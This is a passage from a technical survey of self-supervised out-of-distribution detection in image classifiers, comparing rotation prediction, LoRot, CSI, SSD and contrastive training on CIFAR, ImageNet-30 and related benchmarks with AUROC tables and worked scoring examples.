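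Their robustness experiments do isolate the effect of rotation training, because accuracy depends only on the class head, but they measure classification rather than anomaly detection. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by fog, blur, noise and other effects, rotation training raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (94.7% to 95.5%). Adding rotated images as ordinary training data, without a rotation head, lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 63.7%. Another experiment used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes pixels in small steps to increase the classifier's loss, with each pixel limited to a total change of 8/255 of the brightness range. A network trained to withstand such attacks classified 44.8% of the attacked images correctly. Rotation training raised this to 50.4%, although accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 83.5%.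 When some of the training labels were wrong, rotation training lowered the average error from 27.4% to 21.8%.

### Scoring with the transformation head alone

Golan and El-Yaniv had already built a two-headed classifier in 2018, as a side experiment to their one-class work. One head predicted which of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an image belonged to, and the other predicted which of 72 geometric transformations had been applied to it. They used the class head only during training, and at test time they computed their simple score from the transformation head's output.

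They compared it with ODIN, a refinement of MSP that slightly alters the image and softens the class probabilities before taking the largest one. With resized Tiny ImageNet images as the anomalies, their detector reached an AUROC of 95.7%, against 92.1% for ODIN. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 96.1% against ODIN's 89.0% with normal images as positives, and 95.4% against 93.6% with anomalies as positives.

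A transformation score can thus beat a score based on class probabilities, at least on this test. But the test is poor, since even Ahmed and Courville's crude pixel model passes it easily. They also point out that Tiny ImageNet shares classes with CIFAR-10, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds, so a detector that flags a resized photograph of a frog is responding to its appearance rather than its subject.

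Golan and El-Yaniv did not report results without the class head, so the experiment does not show whether the labels improved the transformation score.

### Scoring with the class head alone

In a complementary experiment, Ahmed and Courville trained classifiers with and without a rotation head. They scored both with MSP and ODIN using only the class probabilities, so any difference must come from the training.

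They ran the left-out-class test on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a similar ten-class dataset, with three runs for each held-out class. For the finer versions of the test, they used five groups of related classes from ImageNet.

Ahmed and Courville's rotation head is a single extra layer, and training alternates between the two tasks. As in the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, the class head does not learn from rotated images. Learning from them would require features that stay the same when the image turns, whereas the rotation head needs features that change. Ahmed and Courville feared that the network would then keep two separate sets of features, and neither task would help the other. They chose the weight of the rotation loss by classification accuracy on validation data, so anomalies did not influence the choice.

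The table gives average precision with MSP. The guessing level is the share of anomalies in the test set.

| Normal data | Guessing | Classes only | Classes and rotation | Accuracy, classes only | Accuracy, classes and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 40.2% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 85.8% | 89.9% |
| Hounds (12 kinds) | 8.3% | 23.9% | 24.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
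| Cars (10 kinds) | 10.0% | 21.5% | 21.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
| Snakes (9 kinds) | 11.1% | 18.6% | 20.2% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| Spiders (6 kinds) | 16.7% | 21.2% | 22.9% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Fungi (6 kinds) | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% |

The 5.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 is many times the standard deviation across runs, which was below half a point. ODIN improved almost as much, from 36.6% to 41.6%. So rotation training makes the class probabilities more useful for detecting anomalies, even if the detector never rotates a test image.

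Two classes account for half of the CIFAR-10 gain. Average precision rose from 38.1% to 53.1% with cats left out, and from 40.9% to 52.4% with frogs left out. Ships and deer gained only about a point each with MSP and lost a little with ODIN. Left-out automobiles remained the hardest to detect, at 17.4%, perhaps because a classifier trained on trucks tends to classify cars as trucks.

Within the ImageNet groups, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and for hounds, cars, spiders and fungi the standard deviations were about as large as the gains or larger. Rotation prediction may help little here because a network can learn which way up a car usually goes without learning what distinguishes a jeep from a minivan. The groups are also small, with 7,800 to 14,864 training images each.

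Ahmed and Courville then replaced rotation with contrastive predictive coding, in which the network predicts the features of one image patch from the patches above it. Average precision with MSP rose for all five ImageNet groups. It rose by 2.4 points for cars, compared with 0.1 from rotation, and by 2.9 points for fungi. These experiments used a lighter network, so the gains are not strictly comparable with those from rotation, but they suggest that rotation is not the only auxiliary task that helps a labelled classifier.

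Rotation training also improved classification accuracy, which might itself explain the better detection. To test this, Ahmed and Courville trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with a 16×16 square near the middle masked out. Its accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, but its average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%, a drop within the variation between runs. The control shows that a small gain in accuracy need not improve detection. It would have been a stronger test if masking had raised accuracy by 0.8 points, as rotation did.

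### Rotating part of the image

Moon, Kim and Heo (2022), in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, argued that rotating the whole image suits a network trained without labels better than it suits a classifier. When they trained both the class head and the rotation head of a CIFAR-10 classifier on rotated images, its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.4%. Training the class head only on upright images avoids this problem, but the network must then process several versions of every image. When they re-ran the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, it needed five times as many passes through the network as ordinary training.

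Their alternative, LoRot (localizable rotation), rotates only a patch and trains both heads on the same altered image. There are two versions:

- LoRot-I picks a random square, from two pixels wide to half the width of the image, and rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The extra head predicts which of the four angles the program used.
- LoRot-E divides the image into quarters and rotates one of them. The extra head predicts both the quarter and the angle, which makes 16 labels. Four of these labels describe the same unaltered image, since a rotation by 0 degrees changes nothing in any quarter. Moon and colleagues kept the duplicates so that the network would see the original image more often.

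The loss is the usual class loss plus 0.1 times the loss of the extra head. To check that the rotated patches do little harm to the image, Moon and colleagues tested a classifier trained on unaltered images. With whole-image rotation, its accuracy on the altered validation images was 58% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 94% for LoRot-I and 90% for LoRot-E.

At test time, LoRot discards the extra head and scores the unaltered image by the KL divergence of the class probabilities from uniform. The results therefore show the auxiliary task's effect on the classifier, as in Ahmed and Courville's experiments. Moon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and averaged five runs for each method they trained themselves. The table shows AUROC for four of their six test sets and the mean over all six. The "fixed" LSUN pictures come from Tack and colleagues.

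| Method | SVHN | LSUN, resized | LSUN, fixed | CIFAR-100 | Mean of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 84.6% | 90.9% | 84.3% | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| CutMix | 75.5% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Joint class and rotation labels | 89.1% | 90.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 87.0% |
| Whole-image rotation | 96.1% | 97.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| LoRot-I | 92.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
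| LoRot-E | 94.4% | 98.7% | 94.1% | 90.6% | 94.8% |

The whole-image method again beat the plain classifier on every set, this time by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100. The baseline was weaker than the one Hendrycks and colleagues used, which left more room for improvement. LoRot did slightly better than the whole-image method on five of the six sets and used a fifth as many passes in training.

The row for joint labels comes from a method that gives each combination of class and rotation its own label, such as "ship at 90 degrees", and then trains a single head to match the combined prediction over all the rotations. This method barely improved on the plain classifier, so the way the rotation task is attached to the classifier evidently matters, as well as the choice of training images.

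SVHN is the only set where whole-image rotation still did better than LoRot. This may be because the whole-image detector also uses its rotation errors, which may be especially informative on images as unlike CIFAR-10 as digits, though the experiment does not test this directly. Moon and colleagues suggest instead that rotating a small patch of a house number makes no visible difference against a plain background. That seems less likely, because LoRot trains on CIFAR-10 and does not rotate anything at test time, so the network is never given a rotated patch of a house number.

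LoRot also helped classifiers that already used contrastive learning. Moon and colleagues tested LoRot and whole-image rotation on a larger network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together images of the same class. The mean AUROC was 97.0% without an auxiliary task, 96.9% with whole-image rotation on separate copies, and 97.9% with either version of LoRot. Whole-image rotation raised the score on the resized LSUN and ImageNet pictures but lowered it on the other four sets, including CIFAR-100. Both kinds of rotation helped in the PGD test, where accuracy under attack rose from 46.5% to 49.3% with whole-image rotation and to 52.8% with LoRot-E.

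Moon and colleagues attribute LoRot's success to richer features. They reason that to recognise that a patch has been rotated, the network has to attend to a head, a leg or a wheel that it might otherwise ignore. Their own test of patch sizes fits this explanation poorly. The plain classifier averaged 86.1%, and LoRot-I averaged 95.1% with patches half as wide as the image. With patches fixed at 2×2 pixels, far too small to hold a head or a wheel, LoRot-I still averaged 93.6%, so most of the gain appeared even when the rotated patch contained no recognisable part of an object.

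Moon and colleagues think that small patches act more like data augmentation, small random changes to the training images that keep a network from memorising them. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, did not help on average, but it also blends the two images' labels, and they scored it by MSP instead of the KL divergence. A closer control would rotate the patches without training a head to predict the rotation. They do not report one, so the effect of predicting the rotation cannot be separated from the effect of training on altered images.

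## Contrastive training against rotated copies

In the detectors described so far, a network learns to predict how an image has been rotated. In CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), Tack and colleagues also train the network to give an image and its rotated copies different features. Trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, CSI averages 94.3% AUROC, compared with 90.1% for the three-headed network of Hendrycks and colleagues.

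### SimCLR on a batch of two images

CSI modifies SimCLR, a contrastive method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image by cropping a random part, resizing it to full size and distorting the colours. The backbone turns each copy into features, and a small network called the projection head turns the features into a vector z.

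The loss depends only on the directions of these vectors. It uses the cosine similarity, sim(a, b), which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For copy i, whose partner from the same image is copy j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where k runs over every copy in the batch except i itself. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and Tack and colleagues set it to 0.5.

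If the batch holds two photographs, ship A and ship B, the program makes four copies: A1, A2, B1 and B2. Copy A1 has one partner, A2, and two negatives, B1 and B2. If its similarity is 0.8 to A2, 0.2 to B1 and 0 to B2, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1. The loss for A1 is −log(4.95/7.44), or about 0.41. A network that gave every copy the same vector would have a higher loss of log 3, or 1.10, so the loss discourages the collapse that affects some one-class methods. Each of the four copies serves as copy i in turn, and training minimises the average loss.

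Colour distortion was essential because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Without it, a network could match the crops by colour rather than by content. Chen and colleagues found that when they used only one kind of alteration, whichever it was, the network could match the copies almost perfectly and still learn poor features.

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* that SimCLR is an odd fit for the one-class setting. Both photographs in the example show ships, and the loss still pushes their vectors apart, whereas a one-class detector should place all ships close together. With many negatives, the loss is lowest when the vectors spread evenly in all directions, so an anomaly has a normal image nearby wherever its vector falls.

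### Rotated copies as different images

CSI rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees before the usual alterations, and treats the four results as different images. The two ships become eight images, and altering each one twice gives 16 copies. An upright copy of ship A still has one partner, the other upright copy of ship A, but it now has 14 negatives, eight from ship B and six from ship A at the other three angles.

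Those six can dominate the loss. Suppose the upright copy has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.7 to each rotated copy of ship A and 0.1 to each copy of ship B. Its loss is about 2.07. If training lowers the similarity to the rotated copies to 0 and changes nothing else, the loss falls to 1.43. Training therefore strongly favors features that change when the image is rotated.

A rotation head on the backbone also predicts which of the four angles the program used, as in earlier detectors. The total loss is the equally weighted sum of the contrastive and rotation losses. Tack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 1,000 passes through the training set. According to their code's instructions, each batch of 512 images consists of 128 photographs, each at four angles.

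Tack and colleagues regard the rotated copies as stand-ins for anomalies. They chose rotation because a detector built on plain SimCLR could tell rotated images from upright ones with an AUROC of 85.2%, higher than for the other alterations they tried, such as blurring, noise or shuffling pieces of the image. In their tests, adding real outlier images as extra negatives made detection worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss also separating the outliers from each other, which does not help detection.

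The loss treats upright images the same as rotated ones, since it pushes all four versions apart equally. Sohn and colleagues independently developed nearly the same training method but explain it differently. They argue that the rotated copies take up part of the space of directions, which leaves the upright normal images in a smaller region and makes anomalies easier to isolate. One referee of Tack and colleagues' paper complained that it did not clearly explain why the alterations help.

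### The test score

To score a new image x, CSI compares it with the training images x₁, …, x_M at each of the four rotations S. The contrastive part of the score for one rotation is

maxₘ sim(z(S(xₘ)), z(S(x))) · ‖z(S(x))‖.

The detector's score has two parts at each of the four rotations. The first is the new image's similarity to the nearest training image, multiplied by the length of the new image's vector. The detector divides this by the average vector length of the training images at that rotation, so that no angle dominates the sum. The second is the rotation head's raw output for the correct angle, before softmax, divided by its average over the training images. The final score adds both parts over all four rotations, and a higher score means a more normal image.

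The table shows an example with invented numbers. To keep it short, each image has the same values at every rotation. The training images have an average vector length of 40 and an average rotation output of 10.

| | New ship | Tulip |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest training image | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Vector length | 40 | 24 |
| Contrastive part, one rotation | 0.95 × 40/40 = 0.95 | 0.70 × 24/40 = 0.42 |
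| Rotation head's output for the correct angle | 9.5 | 6 |
| Rotation part, one rotation | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Score over four rotations | 7.60 | 4.08 |

The training images themselves average 8, because each is its own nearest neighbour.

Tack and colleagues improved the score further by averaging it over ten random alterations of the test image for each rotation, so the network processes 40 copies of every test image. With one alteration per rotation, or four copies, the mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 92.2%. With 40 copies it was 94.1%, and fixing the size of the crops raised it to 94.3%. About half of CSI's lead over the 90.1% of Hendrycks and colleagues thus depends on this averaging. Processing this many copies is not unusual in the field, however, since the detector of Hendrycks and colleagues processes 36 copies of each image and Golan and El-Yaniv's processes 72.

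The code differs slightly from the formula. A modified version of the code by Tack and colleagues averages the vectors of the altered copies, then measures the length of the average. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so an image whose features vary a lot from one crop to the next gets a lower score.

Finding the nearest training image takes extra computation. Tack and colleagues reduced this by grouping the training vectors into clusters and comparing the test image only with the cluster centres. With one centre for every hundred training images, or about 50 for a CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

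### Why the length of the vector matters

Vector length detects anomalies better than similarity does, which is surprising because the contrastive loss ignores length. The table gives the mean one-class AUROC for the contrastive part of the score with CSI-trained networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 90.1% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| Length only | 92.7% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
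| Similarity × length | 93.3% | 88.8% | 89.3% |

A referee called Tack and colleagues' use of vector length poorly motivated, and the team could only suggest that lengthening the vectors is an easy way to align two copies of an image. If the distance between the tips of two vectors stays the same, the angle between them shrinks as the vectors grow.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, derived a fuller explanation of why familiar images have longer vectors. Changing a vector's length does not affect its cosine similarity to other vectors, so the gradient of the loss is at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras, a step at right angles can only make the vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 takes a vector of length 10 to √101, about 10.05. Vectors of images that resemble many training images receive the most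 such steps and grow longest. An unfamiliar image resembles few of the images whose vectors training has lengthened, so its own vector tends to be shorter.

The proof assumes that each vector moves independently, but a real network uses the same weights for all images, so a training step for one image also moves the vectors of the others. Draganov and colleagues therefore also measured vector lengths in trained networks. After SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. Training on CIFAR-100 instead reversed the pattern, so the CIFAR-100 images alone don't explain the short vectors.

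### One-class results

Tack and colleagues compared CSI with earlier detectors on three one-class tests.

| Normal data | Best earlier auxiliary-task result | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100, one superclass | 79.8% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet-30, one class | 85.7% | 91.6% |

Hendrycks and colleagues published the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 figures in the middle column. The CIFAR-100 figure comes from Tack and colleagues, who re-ran the method with rotation and translation heads. They ran CSI five times on CIFAR-10 but only once on each of the other two datasets. One referee of their paper first doubted that the comparison was fair, then withdrew the objection after their reply.

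The re-runs on CIFAR-10 used the same ResNet-18 as CSI, so a better backbone does not explain CSI's lead there. Rotation and translation together reached 89.8%, close to the published 90.1%. Rotation alone reached 88.4%, five points above the published 83.3%. Translation added only 1.4 points in the re-runs, compared with 6.8 in the original experiment, so much of its apparent value seems to depend on the network and training settings.

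CSI did better than the earlier methods on every CIFAR-10 class. Aeroplanes gained most, with AUROC rising from 77.5% in the published results to 89.9%, and cats remained the hardest class at 86.4%. The errors are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. With cats as the normal class, the AUROC against dogs was 67.0%. With deer as normal, it was 69.0% against horses, and with trucks as normal, it was 72.3% against cars.

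Tack and colleagues say that these confusions match human intuition, but several occur in only one direction. A detector trained on cars scored 95.0% against trucks, and one trained on horses scored 94.2% against deer. A detector trained on aeroplanes scored only 74.1% against cars, which hardly look like aeroplanes, while one trained on cars scored 99.3% against aeroplanes. Cars and horses may be hard to detect as anomalies because their upright position is so obvious that a network trained on another class can still recognise their rotations.

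CSI improved results on all 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses, especially where Golan and El-Yaniv's method had struggled. Compared with the re-run of rotation and translation, it raised the AUROC from 62.1% to 81.5% for invertebrates other than insects, from 71.3% to 88.9% for flowers and from 66.8% to 83.9% for insects. A rotation head does badly on subjects with no usual upright orientation, but contrasting an image with its rotated copies only requires the copies to look different. A photograph of a spider from above, for example, looks different after a quarter turn. That would explain the pattern, though Tack and colleagues report no separate results for the two losses on CIFAR-100.

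CSI must lose its advantage when images look the same at every angle, and in a test on textures, rotation made detection worse. The referee who questioned vector length also doubted that rotation would be enough outside curated datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Tack and colleagues left out methods that train on real outliers. CSI scored lower than the outlier-exposure baseline did when Ruff and colleagues later re-tested that baseline.

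### Where the gain arises

Tack and colleagues trained networks with each part of the loss separately. All results are for one-class CIFAR-10.

| Training | Score at test time | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Similarity × length | 87.9% |
| Rotation head only | Rotation head | 88.6% |
| Contrast with rotated copies | Similarity × length over four rotations | 91.6% |
| Contrast with rotated copies, and rotation head | Both parts | 94.3% |

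Neither plain contrastive learning nor rotation prediction matches the earlier 90.1% by itself. Contrasting the rotated copies adds 3.7 points to SimCLR, and the rotation head adds another 2.7. But the anomaly score also differs from row to row, so part of each gain could come from the score rather than the training.

A second experiment kept the fully trained CSI network and changed only the score. Similarity times length reached 91.3% with a single copy of the test image and 93.3% with all the rotations and random alterations. The rotation head alone reached 93.8%, half a point below the full score. A rotation head in a network trained only to predict rotations had reached 88.6%. Contrastive training therefore helps mainly by giving the rotation head better features, and the nearest-neighbour comparison adds little to that head.

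The comparison with SimCLR has another weakness. Both methods used batches of 512 images, but a CSI batch contains only 128 different photographs. If both trained for the same number of passes through the data, CSI updated its network four times as often. Having fewer normal photographs per batch may also help in itself, since Sohn and colleagues recommend moderate batches in the one-class setting to keep the vectors from spreading out too evenly.

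Sohn and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the effects of training from those of scoring. They discarded the length of the feature vectors, used no rotation head in their contrastive networks, and scored images with a kernel density estimate, which measures how crowded the training features are around the new image's features.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
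| Rotation prediction | Rotation head | 86.8% | 80.3% |
| Rotation prediction | Density | 89.3% | 81.9% |
| Rotation prediction with a projection head | Density | 91.3% | 84.1% |
| Contrastive | Density | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Contrastive with rotated copies | Density | 92.4% | 86.5% |

Treating rotated copies as different images added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 when the score was held fixed, close to the 3.7 that Tack and colleagues found, so the benefit is unlikely to come from CSI's particular score. Rotation prediction also looks better in this table than in CSI's own ablation. A better score and a projection head raised its result on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points without any contrastive learning, to within about a point of the contrastive method. The contrastive method still led by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100.

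### Training on many classes without labels

CSI's lead over rotation prediction was much larger in the unlabelled multi-class setting. Tack and colleagues trained on all 30 ImageNet-30 classes without labels and took the anomalies from eight other datasets. They ran each method five times.

| Anomalies | Rotation prediction | Rotation and translation | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 76.5% | 74.5% | 90.5% |
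| Dogs | 77.2% | 77.8% | 97.1% |
| Pets | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.2% |
| Flowers | 87.2% | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| Food-101 | 72.7% | 71.6% | 89.2% |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 52.6% | 53.1% | 78.3% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 70.9% | 70.0% | 87.1% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| Mean | 74.6% | 74.1% | 89.9% |

Rotation prediction did little better than guessing on Places-365. Scenes usually have a clear top and bottom, and a network trained on images of 30 kinds of object in their surroundings has probably learned cues, such as sky and ground, that work just as well on new scenes. Its rotation errors would then not help identify those scenes as anomalies. CSI can also use similarity and length, which do not depend on rotation errors, but Places-365 was its worst dataset too.

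Adding translation did not help here, though it did in the one-class tests. CSI's results also vary in ways that subject matter does not easily explain. It scored 97.1% on photographs of dogs but only 85.2% on the Pets collection of cats and dogs.

### Resizing artefacts in two popular test sets

Tack and colleagues ran the same test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and noticed that two widely used sets of anomalies were flawed. ODIN's developers had made them by shrinking pictures from LSUN and ImageNet to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels with a faulty resizing operation, which left visible noise.

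To show how much this noise reveals, Tack and colleagues built a detector without a neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for the training images. They then made corrected test sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROC with unlabelled CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Anomalies | Pixel differences only | Rotation prediction | Rotation and translation | CSI |
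|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 83.2% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

Counting pixel differences worked better than either earlier self-supervised detector on the original LSUN images, but no better than guessing on the corrected ones. The scores of all three trained detectors also fell, by 4 to 12 points, so the original sets had inflated them. CSI's scores fell least, and its lead over rotation and translation grew from 4.7 to 8.7 points on LSUN and from 3.4 to 6.6 on ImageNet.

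The fall on ImageNet is partly due to the resizing and partly to a change in classes. The original set draws on 200 ImageNet classes, while the corrected one uses 26 of the classes in ImageNet-30, leaving out airliners, ambulances, parking meters and schooners because CIFAR-10 has similar classes. Both LSUN sets cover ten kinds of scene, so comparing them gives a better measure of the effect of resizing. SVHN has the same weakness as the original sets, but to a lesser degree, since pixel differences alone reach 85.9% there.

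### The version with class labels

For labelled data, Tack and colleagues extended supervised contrastive learning by giving each combination of class and rotation its own label. Training then pulls the features of upright ships together and pushes them away from those of both upright cats and sideways ships. They then trained linear classifiers on the learned features and used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. One version classifies only the upright image, while another averages the outputs for all four rotations, which takes four times as long.

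They also measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. It is zero if the two always match, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Calibration error | SVHN | LSUN, corrected | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.0% | 6.4% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
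| Supervised contrastive | 93.8% | 5.6% | 97.3% | 91.6% | 88.6% |
| CSI, upright only | 94.8% | 4.4% | 96.5% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| CSI, four rotations | 96.1% | 3.5% | 97.9% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

CSI improved accuracy and calibration as well as detection. On ImageNet-30, with four rotations, it raised accuracy from the ordinary classifier's 94.3% to 97.8%, cut calibration error from 5.1% to 2.2% and raised the mean AUROC over the eight test sets from 90.1% to 95.0%. Supervised contrastive learning without rotated copies had a mean AUROC of 90.2%, almost the same as the ordinary classifier's, so the detection gain on this dataset came from adding the rotations.

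Tack and colleagues describe the improvement in AUROC as consistent across all benchmarks, but on SVHN the upright-only version of CSI did slightly worse than supervised contrastive learning. They also did not compare the labelled version with the simpler two-headed classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues, which had reached 90.9% against CIFAR-100 with a different backbone, about the same as upright-only CSI.

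Labels added surprisingly little. Against CIFAR-100, CSI scored 89.2% without labels, higher than the ordinary classifier scored with them. On ImageNet-30, CSI without labels and the ordinary classifier had nearly the same mean AUROC (89.9% and 90.1%), but CSI was better on food (89.2% to 79.8%) and the classifier was better on scenes (90.5% to 78.3%).

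## Contrastive features with a distance score

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) omitted the rotations that CSI uses in both training and scoring. It learns features by plain contrastive learning, then measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as unlabelled normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, it reached an AUROC of 90.6%, slightly above CSI's 89.2%.

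### How SSD works

Training uses SimCLR, with no rotation head and no rotated copies among the negatives.

After training, SSD collects the backbone's features for every training image and groups them with k-means. This algorithm assigns each feature vector to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. For each cluster m, SSD then calculates the mean μₘ and the covariance matrix Σₘ, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The anomaly score for an image with features z is

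minₘ (z − μₘ)ᵀ Σₘ⁻¹ (z − μₘ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. A higher score means a more anomalous image. Salehi and colleagues point out that the method suits several settings because it does not need to solve a classification task.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean, in units of the data's spread in that direction. Suppose the network produces two features and the training images form one cluster centred on (0, 0). The first feature has a standard deviation of 4, the second has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The table compares two new images.

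| | New ship, at (6, 0) | Tulip, at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance from the mean | 6 | 2 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 6/4 = 1.5 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
| SSD score (squared) | 2.25 | 16 |

The ship is three times as far from the mean as the tulip in Euclidean distance. But training images often differ from the mean by 6 in the first feature, and almost never by 2 in the second. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this difference in spread, so it identifies the tulip as the anomaly.

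Real features show a similar pattern. Sehwag and colleagues tested how well each direction of variation in CIFAR-10 features separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions with the widest spread dominate plain distance, but they were the least useful for detection. Dividing the distance along each direction by the spread in that direction gives the narrower directions more weight.

### One cluster is enough

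A single cluster worked best on CIFAR-10 with features from the last block of the network, even though the dataset has ten classes. Sehwag and colleagues give one-cluster results with their code. With one cluster, k-means is unnecessary, and the score is the distance from the mean of all the training images' features.

One possible reason is that smaller clusters make the covariance harder to estimate. The network is a ResNet-50 whose last block outputs 2,048 features, so each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A single cluster would use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to estimate these entries, while ten clusters would have about 5,000 images each. Estimation errors affect the score most in directions where the features vary little, because there the score divides by a small number.

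### SSD's results

The table gives the one-cluster results with unlabelled CIFAR-10 as the normal data. FPR95 treats normal images as positives.

| Anomalies | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 50.8% |
| Textures | 97.6% | 14.6% |
| Blobs | 98.8% | 4.7% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 2.1% |

Despite the high AUROC on CIFAR-100, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images lets through half the anomalies. SSD and CSI are practically tied on SVHN (99.6% and 99.8%).

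SSD slightly outperforms CSI on CIFAR-100 without using rotation. Its network was larger than CSI's ResNet-18, however, so the lead does not show that rotation does harm. SSD needs one pass through the network per test image, while CSI's main score needs 40.

On one-class CIFAR-10, SSD averages 90.0%, level with the rotation and translation network of Hendrycks and colleagues but 4.3 points below CSI. The difference from the multi-class setting may come from the variety of the training images. With ten classes, contrastive learning has to separate trucks from frogs, and the features it learns for this can also separate unfamiliar objects, whereas training on ships alone can only teach it what distinguishes one ship from another.

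Sehwag and colleagues also tried two kinds of extra information. In the few-outlier version, the detector gets between one and five images from each class of the dataset that supplies the anomalies. The score is the new image's distance from the training data minus its distance from these known outliers, so an image that resembles the outliers scores higher. This improved detection, but the detector had considerable help. When the anomalies come from CIFAR-100, five images per class give it 500 examples from the same classes as the test anomalies. Outlier exposure uses many more images but normally keeps the test classes out of training.

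The labelled version replaces the SimCLR loss with supervised contrastive learning, and the labels also improved detection. It reached 78.3% with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, but this figure comes from a softmax output rather than the Mahalanobis score, so it is not evidence for the distance score.

### Contrastive training for labelled classifiers

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) had already combined contrastive learning with a distance-based score for classifiers trained with labels. They argue that training an ordinary classifier only requires it to learn enough to tell its classes apart, so it may miss whatever makes an anomaly unusual.

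They illustrate this with points on a plane. Two normal classes differ only in their horizontal position, while the anomalies differ in their vertical position. A network trained only to classify can discard the vertical position, and its AUROC was 67%. Contrastive training requires the network to distinguish individual points, so it keeps both coordinates, and the AUROC rose to 100%.

For images, Winkens and colleagues first train the network with the contrastive loss alone, then for a shorter time with the contrastive loss and the usual class loss together. The class loss uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Smoothing keeps each class in a tight cluster. Without it, the network can keep lowering its loss by pushing features further out, which spreads each class.

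They then fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class c. The score is

max꜀ [ −(z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ꜀⁻¹ (z − μ꜀) − log((2π)ⁿ det Σ꜀) ],

where n is the number of features. The first term is SSD's distance with the sign reversed, and the second lowers the score for classes whose features spread widely. Here a higher score means a more normal image.

The table gives the AUROC for each combination of label smoothing and contrastive training. All four networks use the Gaussian score, and each figure is the average of five runs.

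| Training | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 anomalies | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 anomalies | CIFAR-10 normal, SVHN anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

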